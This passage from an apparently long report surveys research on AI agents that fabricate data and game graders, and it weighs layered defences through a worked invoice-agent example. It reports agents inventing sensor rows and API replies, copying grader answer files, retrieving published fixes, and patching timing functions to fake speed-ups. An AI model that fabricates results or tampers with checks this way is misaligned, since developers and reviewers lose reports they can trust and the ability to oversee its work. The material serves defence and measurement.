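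*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) applies a similar idea to research. It has 33 scenarios, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct. In each scenario, the agent can't finish the task properly, and the only correct response is to say so. Seven models attempted every scenario, giving 231 runs, and human annotators labelled the results using checklists written in advance.

The annotators found explicit misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6%. In another 43 they found no misconduct but judged the work flawed, so 34.2% of runs had a problem of some kind. The researchers built the tasks to create integrity dilemmas, and their standard prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, so these rates don't estimate how often AI research goes wrong.

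In one scenario, the agent had to analyse sensor readings from a file that contained column headings but no data. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows. It gave average vibration and temperature readings, named four machines that were not in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

Yang and colleagues ran the three missing-data scenarios again with and without the pressure to finish. Each version had 63 runs.

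| | Pressure to finish | No pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task with synthetic data | 36 (57.1%) | 35 (55.6%) |
| Agent did not disclose the fabrication | 13 (20.6%) | 2 (3.2%) |

Removing the pressure made the agents much more open about inventing data but hardly changed how often they did it. (The paper also says that every model made up data in all three scenarios, which is inconsistent with these counts.) Disclosure makes fabrication easier to find, but it doesn't make the report reliable, because agents often mentioned a limitation in one section without changing the main findings and recommendations. A detector that only looks for a disclaimer would pass such a report.

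The invoice developers could create their own impossible task by asking the agent for the program's running time on a second server that they have switched off. Any timing the agent reports must be invented. If it reports a timing in 12 of 60 attempts, its fabrication rate on tasks like this is probably between 12% and 32%, and the developers have 12 known fabrications they can use to test their detectors.

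### Reading the paper or reading the logs

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) measured how much better a detector works when it sees more than the final paper. They gave two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the task of writing a program that classifies rows of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would mean something had gone wrong.

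One version of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), lists the individual runs. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported test accuracies between 97% and 100%. It had used part of the dataset or made up a new one, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. It hadn't looked at the test answers. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run, but a check for implausibly high results would have missed it because the reported accuracy of 66% was below the 70% ceiling for that run.

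The researchers then built an auditor from a language model and gave it a set of projects, half of which contained a known fault. The faults included choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics and reporting only the best results. Another was dataset fabrication, which they define as replacing, altering, cutting down or inventing data without clearly saying so.

The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it saw only the paper, compared with 50% for guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. The paper leaves out most of what the auditor needs. For example, an auditor can spot selective reporting by comparing the paper with the log of every experiment, but someone who reads only the paper doesn't know that the unreported experiments exist.

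The 81.5% figure may be optimistic for real use, because Luo and colleagues inserted some of the faults themselves, including all the leaked test data and misused metrics, and wrote detection rules for each kind of fault. An auditor would probably do worse on a fault that nobody had anticipated. In SciIntegrity-Bench, automatic scoring stayed below 85% accuracy even when the scoring model had a checklist for the scenario and the full record of the run.

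Logs can also be false if the agent writes them. One SciIntegrity-Bench task required a call to an outside AI service, but the agent had no access key. Qwen3.5 invented the service's reply, including a message identifier and usage statistics, and wrote its report as if the call had worked. Logs therefore have to come from software that the agent can't modify, and the grader needs the same protection.

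### Reviewers who raise concerns and still accept

A reviewer's suspicion of fabrication has no effect unless it changes the decision. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three OpenAI models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1), acting as reviewers, could recognise papers whose experiments had never taken place.

When reviewing papers, o3 and o4-mini often flagged a problem and recommended acceptance anyway. Across six groups of fabricated papers, o3 gave an acceptance-level score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. For o4-mini the range was 50% to 100%, although it flagged so few papers that these percentages are rough.

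The researchers then required each review to include an integrity check. The share of papers that drew at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. The study doesn't establish why. Part of the rise may have come from real papers, since the study doesn't give separate acceptance rates for real and fabricated papers in this comparison.

As a detector, o3 did best with the integrity check, flagging 81.6% of the fabricated papers but also 44.9% of the real ones. When it only had to look for fabrication, without writing a review, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. GPT-4.1 flagged nothing with the integrity check. Jiang and colleagues used only about 50 papers of each kind, so o3's true rate of false alarms with the integrity check could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 59%.

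If many people rely on reviewers like these, the problem may sustain itself. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who choose between exploratory research and work aimed at getting accepted, and reviewers who choose between careful and superficial checks. Superficial reviewing makes acceptance-oriented work more rewarding, and the extra papers make superficial reviewing more tempting. Under some conditions both habits become stable, and a few careful reviewers can't reverse them. The model uses illustrative numbers and doesn't predict outcomes at any particular conference.

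### When fabrication is rare

Half the papers in the test of o3 were fabricated. The share is probably much lower in practice, so at the same error rates, a larger share of flags would be false.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers are fabricated. With a detection rate of 81.6%, o3 would flag about 41 of them and miss nine. With a false-alarm rate of 44.9%, it would also flag about 427 of the 950 honest papers. Only about 9% of the flagged papers would be fabricated.

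In general, if a share *p* of papers is fabricated, and the detector flags a share *d* of the fabricated papers and a share *f* of the honest ones, then:

fabricated share of flagged papers = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to three detectors, the last of which is hypothetical. The middle one uses figures from the 2025 version of Luo's study, where an auditor with access to logs and code caught 78.3% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30.0% of sound ones. Those faults were broader than fabrication, so the comparison is rough.

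| Share of papers that are fabricated | o3 with integrity check (81.6% detection, 44.9% false alarms) | Auditor with logs and code (78.3%, 30.0%) | Hypothetical detector (80%, 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 45% |
| 5% | 9% | 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 31% | 39% | 95% |
| 50% | 65% | 72% | 99% |

The three detection rates are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from false alarms. If 5% of papers are fabricated, o3 would have to reduce its false alarm rate from 44.9% to about 4.3% for half of the papers it flags to be fabricated.

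A weak detector can still help people decide which papers to check first. If they investigated all 467 flagged papers, they would find about 41 fabrications, compared with about 23 if they picked 467 papers at random. But a flag is a poor basis for rejecting a paper or giving an agent zero reward. Jiang and colleagues recommend treating automatic flags as a reason for further checks and giving authors a chance to appeal.

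### Tracing numbers to runs

Further checks are much easier when each number in a report is linked to the experiment that produced it. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) gives the example of a report that claims 94.3% accuracy when the saved metrics file shows 76.2%. A judge reading the report has no reason to doubt the higher figure, but a program that looks up the run and compares the two numbers will find the error. EviBound therefore requires evidence that a program can check, such as an identifier for a finished run, its logs and its result files.

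Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, extend this to other kinds of claim. A citation must lead to a real work that supports the claim, a description of a method must match the code, and a conclusion must follow from claims that have already passed. Their research system attaches a source to each factual claim before it writes the paper. It then checks the finished draft again, because rewriting can introduce errors.

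ScientistOne's developers also audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five research systems, by rerunning the submitted code and comparing its score with the one in the paper. Only 42% of the worst system's papers passed. In another check, up to 21% of one system's references didn't exist. ScientistOne passed the score check in all 12 papers reported for it and had no false references among 337. An outside audit would be more convincing, since the developers designed both the system and the audit, but the other systems' failures show that rerunning code can catch reported scores that it doesn't reproduce.

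A result from a real run can still be misleading. The code may exploit the evaluator, and rerunning it would then reproduce the inflated score, so Meng and colleagues inspect the code separately for broken rules. Mistakes can also inflate scores. In one project, Jr. AI Scientist had to distinguish images of familiar kinds of object from unfamiliar ones. The test program supplied the two groups in separate batches, and the agent's code produced a false improvement by adjusting its scores using statistics from each batch.

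Tracing results to the runs that produced them also fails to detect selective reporting. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments and swapped their test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The system never picked that candidate before the swap, but picked it nearly half the time afterwards. If developers make it impossible to fabricate results, an agent could instead run many experiments and report the luckiest result. The record therefore needs to include the runs that the report leaves out.

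For a report with 40 measurements, the invoice team could use the following procedure:

1. Software outside the agent's control gives every run an identifier and saves its code, settings, data and output. This includes failed and abandoned runs.
2. The agent attaches a run identifier to each number in its report. A program compares all 40 numbers with the saved outputs and lists any that have no run or don't match.
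3. After the agent submits the report, the team picks some of the runs at random and repeats them. It includes secondary results, since those are where Jr. AI Scientist's inventions turned up.
4. A person investigates each mismatch. Rounding, a lost file or normal variation between runs may explain it, so the team decides beforehand how large a difference to allow.
5. If the person confirms that the agent invented a result, the report fails, however good the rest of it is.

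The second step takes little computing time, so the team can apply it to every number. Repeating runs takes more, so the team repeats only a sample. Suppose four of the 40 measurements have convincing but false records. Repeating five measurements at random has a 43% chance of including at least one false one, and repeating ten raises the chance to 70%.

Even the smaller sample may be enough to deter the agent, since by the earlier calculation the team needs to catch only about 22% of fabrications if each one caught scores zero. But if a confirmed fabrication lost only a tenth of its 0.90 score, the agent would still get 0.81, compared with 0.70 for honest work, and would score higher by fabricating results even if the team caught it every time.

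The team also has to accept honest reports of failure. *AutoResearch* (2026), which describes another automated research system, treats a negative result as valid when the evidence supports it and an unsupported positive result as invalid. For the invoice agent, a report that a change did not speed anything up should be able to score well if the recorded runs support it.

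## Choosing defences that cover each other's gaps

The invoice team now has more defences to choose from than it can afford to run on every attempt. It could pick the ones that catch the most cheating, but two strong defences that catch the same exploits are hardly better than one. It will probably do better by starting from the exploits:

1. List the known exploit routes and mark which defences close each one.
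2. Find the routes that the current defences leave open.
3. Predict which of these the agent would use next.
4. Add a defence that covers that route.
5. Retest all the defences together, on every route in the list and on honest work.

### The invoice agent's routes and defences

The table covers the whole invoice task, including the written report. "Yes" means the exploit no longer earns credit, and "partly" means it sometimes still does.

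| Exploit route | Compare test files at hand-in | Run original tests on a clean copy | Grade on new hidden invoices | Team times the program itself | Protected record of every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the tests | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Altering the tests, then restoring them | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Hard-coding the answers | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Inventing the results file | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
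| Inventing other measurements in the report | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Reporting only the luckiest run | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Submitting a program that tampers with the timer | No | No | No | No | No |

Running the original tests on a clean copy blocks every exploit that comparing the files blocks, so the team could keep the comparison only to count altered tests.

Suppose the team runs the original tests on a clean copy and grades on hidden invoices. Altered tests and hard-coded answers then earn nothing, but the last four routes remain open. The agent will probably invent the results file, which it has done before and which still scores 0.90, compared with 0.70 for honest work. If the team times each program itself, that route closes too.

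Timing the program also gives the agent something new to attack. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes this on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips. The grader measures speed with an ordinary Python function, and a submitted program can replace that function with one that always returns zero, so the grader reports an infinite speed-up. Another program found the reference program in memory and slowed it down, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. The invoice team could run its timer in a separate process that the submitted program can't reach. It should also add a row to the table whenever a new defence creates a new target.

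### Predicting the next exploit

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found that, with continued training, exploitation tends to move to whichever route still earns a reward. When several routes are open, the team can rank them by how much reward each one earns after allowing for detection, and by how easily the agent could discover it.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose a more formal method, based on the same contract theory as the example of the teacher paid for exam results. They compare the weight an agent effectively gives to some quality with the weight its designers give it:

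*D* = *λr*/*w* + (1 − *λ*)

Here *w* is how much the designers care about the quality, *r* is how strongly the evaluation rewards it, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose *λ* is 0.8 and the invoice team cares equally about every quality, so *w* is always 1. If passing the visible tests has a reward weight of 2, its *D* is 1.8. Readable code and correct totals on unusual invoices have no reward, so *D* is 0.2 for both. We would therefore expect the agent to put too much effort into the visible tests and too little into the other two.

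The team can calculate this before training starts, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a version of the calculation. The library builds a table of evaluation tests against qualities, much like the table of routes and defences, and flags the qualities with poor coverage. But the formula can't show which unmeasured quality will suffer first, because they all have the same *D* when *λ* is fixed. The formula also describes neglected work better than invented work.

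Wang and Huang argue that coverage gets worse as agents gain tools, because developers have to check how tools work in combination as well as separately. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own check, five tools need 15 checks and 20 tools need 210. A team that can build three checks per tool would cover everything with five tools and 29% with 20. This probably overstates the problem, since one check can cover many combinations. Hidden invoices, for example, expose a wrong total whichever tools produced it. The argument is still a reason to prefer checks on the final result and to remove tools that the agent doesn't need.

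### Choosing between an integrity check and fabrication detection

The next defence should be an integrity check if the agent can bypass the grader or a required step, and fabrication detection if the grader has to accept claims it can't recompute.

In one attempt described in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain request identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. It found an index file meant for the grader and copied the answers in two calls. An integrity check was the right response, and once Thaman removed the folder containing the file, the same agent solved the task honestly.

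In the second example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small machine-learning model and report its accuracy. The submission checker checked only for three numbers in a report and a model file, so the agent made up the numbers and created an empty file. Although this is fabrication, the best defence is an integrity check, because a grader can load the model and recompute its accuracy on hidden data. If the experiment had taken weeks and been impractical to repeat, the developers would have needed protected run records and spot checks instead.

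Catching a model that looks up existing answers also calls for an integrity check. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor, a coding-tool company, audited Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that the model had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Its scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. A test for fabrication would have missed the lookups, because the retrieved code was real and worked.

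### Four defences in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* is the most useful test of combined defences because Thaman measured four of them separately and then together. The benchmark's four families of task are building a data pipeline, investigating logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a damaged dataset. Each family has six steps, which an agent can attempt separately or in chains where later steps need earlier results. The agents were 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and their instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring.

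A set of fixed rules searched the record of each attempt for six categories of exploit:

- **Leakage:** taking the answer from information that isn't part of the task.
- **Tampering:** changing the tests, the grader or their settings.
- **Sequence manipulation:** skipping a required step or forging its output.
- **Proxy gaming:** exploiting a weak format check or a flawed metric.
- **Special-casing:** writing a solution that works only on the visible tests.
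- **Denial of evaluation:** crashing or stalling the grader to avoid a low score.

Sequence manipulation made up 31% of exploits and leakage 24%, although a figure caption lists tampering second, at only 19%. Cheating rose sharply in chains of five steps. Thaman attributes the increase to the fifth step being the first graded on hidden criteria, so the agent can't check its own work. If this is right, developers should look for exploits at such steps first.

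The defences were all integrity checks:

| Defence | What it does | Exploit rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% | |
| Stricter grader boundaries | Protects the grader's files and rejects malformed output | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| Reduced file access | Removes files the task doesn't require | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Step verification | Recomputes intermediate results or requires proof of each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
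| Randomised outputs | Changes file names or adds a random code that later files must contain | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| All four | | 0.8% | 87.7% |

With all four defences, task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Exploitation fell by 4.8 to 6.6 percentage points (95% interval), so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

The undefended environment resembled common practice, with the grader's information stored near the agent's files, so a team that already keeps the two apart would gain less. The 6.5% baseline is a little puzzling, because the 13 models' published rates average only 4.6%. It may come from a different mix of tasks.

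### What the defences would achieve if they were independent

If two defences work independently, each one stops the same share of exploits whether or not the other is present, so their effects multiply. Stricter boundaries leave 3.8/6.5, or 58%, of exploits, and reduced file access leaves 4.1/6.5, or 63%. Together, these two would leave:

6.5% × 0.585 × 0.631 ≈ 2.4%

Including step verification, which leaves 68%, and randomised outputs, which leave 80%, gives:

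6.5% × 0.585 × 0.631 × 0.677 × 0.800 ≈ 1.3%

Thaman measured 0.8% with all four defences, somewhat better than the 1.3% predicted if they act independently. The design implies about 3,600 scored steps and chains in each condition. If the tests of single defences were that large, the 95% interval around the prediction would be roughly 0.8% to 2.1%, so the difference may be due to chance.

Thaman doesn't give a figure for using only the best two defences together, but we can calculate limits if we assume that blocked exploits aren't replaced by others. If the two defences overlapped as much as possible in the exploits they stop, 3.8% would remain. If they stopped entirely different exploits, 1.4% would remain. There must be some overlap among all four defences, because their individual reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 6.5 points available to remove.

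Because of displacement, two defences together can reduce cheating more than their separate results suggest. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of attempts, 6% through one route and 4% through another, and half of any blocked cheating moves to a route that is still open. Closing only the larger route leaves 4 + 3 = 7%, and closing only the smaller one leaves 6 + 2 = 8%. Multiplying these effects gives an estimate of 10% × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.6% for closing both, but closing both leaves no cheating if the agent has no other route. If there is a third route, half of the original cheating might move there, leaving 5%.

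### How far to trust the 0.8%

Thaman tested finished models without retraining them in the defended environment. Training there could reinforce whatever exploits remained, so 0.8% is closer to a starting rate than to the rate a developer should expect after thousands of rewarded attempts.

The classification rules may also miss exploits. Thaman read 50 flagged attempts and 50 unflagged ones, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. With a sample this small, up to about 6% of unflagged attempts could still contain exploits, several times the measured rate of 0.8%. The risk of missing exploits is greatest after a fix, when an agent has more reason to try something the rules don't cover. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) has a similar limitation because it is designed to record a hack only when an agent accesses a particular folder. Its rates are therefore a lower bound.

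Finally, models cheated more often on harder versions of the tasks, which had the same exploits but typically took 23 tool calls to solve honestly instead of 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. Sonnet's increase isn't statistically significant alone, but the rate rose for all 13 models. A team that chooses its defences by testing them on easy tasks should repeat the test on the hardest tasks it plans to use.

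### Shared blind spots

Combined defences can also fail more often than they would if their failures were independent, because they may miss the same exploits. Dung and Mai (2025) give an extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if its failures have little in common with those of existing methods.

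The same reasoning applies to detectors. Suppose the invoice team has a language-model judge that misses 20 of 100 exploits. Adding a second judge that misses 25, including 16 that the first judge also misses, would leave 16 undetected. Adding hidden invoices, which miss 40 but whose misses are unrelated to the judge's, would leave about 8 undetected (20% of 40), even though hidden invoices alone are a much weaker detector than the second judge.

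Researchers have known for decades that separate systems can share errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had people independently write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also cites a newer study of 12 AI models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

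Using a different or better model as the second judge may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer and when both are more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated judge went wrong in the same places. Some of these apparent errors may have come from disagreement among the human raters, but a team still shouldn't assume that two judges are independent just because they work differently.

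Training can push an agent towards exploits that a defence misses. When Wong and colleagues penalised cheating detected by a language-model judge, the share of remaining hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly associated with the judge's errors, so neither explains them alone. But a second judge that reads the same explanations could make the same mistakes, whereas a test on hidden invoices doesn't use the explanations.

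The invoice team can measure the overlap by running all its detectors on the same planted exploits. Two detectors that miss 8 and 10 of 40 exploits should have about two misses in common if their errors are unrelated. Six shared misses would be good evidence of a shared blind spot.

### Retesting everything together

Tasks often have several exploits, so developers need to retest after each fix. Zhong, Segal and their team had three AI models attack 1,968 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and found 323 that the models could hack. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. An agent could pass by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a fake display process, or by replacing the program that reports screen sizes with one that prints the expected answer.

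They then automated the repairs with three language-model agents. A "hacker" tries to pass without doing the task, a "fixer" changes the grader to block the exploit, and a "solver" checks that honest work still passes. If the solver fails, the system discards the change. Fixers can also share repairs between tasks that use the same grading software.

On KernelBench, the researchers saved time by replacing the solver with a single reference solution. The final defences blocked every test attack but also rejected every honest solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they disabled a standard function that the reference solution didn't use. After the researchers relaxed the rules that caused this, the grader accepted 98% of honest attempts and still blocked every attack.

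Relaxing the rules worked less well at the fifth round, where the same change let honest solutions through but raised Gemini's success rate when attacking without hints from 0% to 61%. A team that fixed the false alarms then and retested only honest solutions would have made the grader exploitable again without noticing.

The attacker used for testing also matters. In a version of the loop where the hacker couldn't read the grader's code and fixers didn't share repairs, the hacker stopped finding exploits after two rounds. Yet when Zhong and colleagues gave the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro hints about known exploits, 52% of its attacks still worked. The full system, in which the hacker could read the code and fixers shared repairs, reduced this to 0%. The invoice team should retest with an attacker that can see the grader and knows about past exploits, even though its own agent won't have those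 advantages.

### Costs and false alarms

Strict defences can block more honest solutions than exploits. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, the automated repairs reduced successful attacks without hints from 39.2% to 16.7%, but honest passes also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. If an agent cheated in 100 of 1,000 attempts, with the same success rates, the repairs would stop about 23 exploits and reject about 98 honest solutions. The numbers would be equal only if it cheated in about a third of its attempts. Developers might still accept the loss during training, where each rewarded exploit makes more cheating likely. But when they measure an agent that rarely cheats, the repairs could make its score less accurate.

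False alarms also accumulate as a team adds checks. If five checks each wrongly reject 2% of honest attempts, and do so independently, together they reject about 10%. If they all wrongly reject the same unusual programs, the total may be only 2%. This overlap helps, although it is harmful for checks to miss the same exploits.

A detector that costs more to run may make a cheaper one unnecessary. Gabor and colleagues compared hidden tests, a check for edited test files and language-model judges on the EvilGenie benchmark. On problems with sound tests, a GPT-5 judge caught all the known cheating and raised one false alarm, and hidden tests added little. The hidden tests flagged honest attempts that failed on one unusual input, and passed some programs that didn't solve the general problem. The check for edited files also raised false alarms, because Gemini sometimes deleted the test script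 after writing a correct program, apparently to tidy up. But there were only 12 known cases of cheating, and nobody was training the agents against the judge.

Gabor and colleagues still suggest hidden tests as an inexpensive first filter for large studies. The invoice team could run its clean-copy tests, hidden invoices and timings on every attempt, since a computer can do these quickly. It could then send suspicious attempts and a random sample of the others to a judge, and have people review the judge's most serious findings.

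Testing the defences also costs money. Each attempt in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cost between $5 and $50, so 200 attempts would cost between $1,000 and $10,000. The team might run a small retest after every change and save the full one for changes it plans to keep.

### When to replace the proxy

Some proxies aren't worth defending. The invoice team should replace its score if any of the following is true with all its defences running:

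- The score rises while the outside measure falls by more than the margin set beforehand.
- The grader rejects correct work on a large share of tasks.
- The grader can't observe the difference between success and an exploit.
- The checks needed to stop cheating reject more honest work than the team can accept.

The third condition applies to a Terminal Bench task that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. In the test environment, secure and ordinary deletion leave the same visible result, so no check on that result can tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different testing set-up.

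OpenAI has abandoned two coding benchmarks partly for the second reason. Figures in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) imply that the faulty tasks in the audit Rajan cites make up about 16% of the full set of 500. If nobody could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time (80.9%). All the leading models OpenAI tested could also recall the official fix or exact wording from some tasks. Sealing the project history would not have solved either problem.

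In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, a date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the 731 tasks as broken, while software engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The best model scored 80.3%, so if 30% of tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests may explain some of these passes, and Jain's audit suggests that models may have looked up the answers for others.

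Developers can often close a leak that allows cheating, so such cheating alone is not a reason to abandon a benchmark. Faulty tests are a better reason, unless repairing them would take less work than writing new tasks. SWE-bench Pro, which was the recommended alternative for five months, shows why a replacement needs its own audit before anyone relies on it.

For the invoice team, the weakest proxy is the judge's score for the written report. The team could stop rewarding the report and base the whole score on hidden invoices and its own timings. The agent would then gain nothing by inventing measurements for the report or choosing its luckiest run. However, the reports might become less useful, and the agent might write a program that is fast only on invoices of the size the team times. The new table needs a row for this second problem, which the team could guard against by varying the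 size of the invoices.
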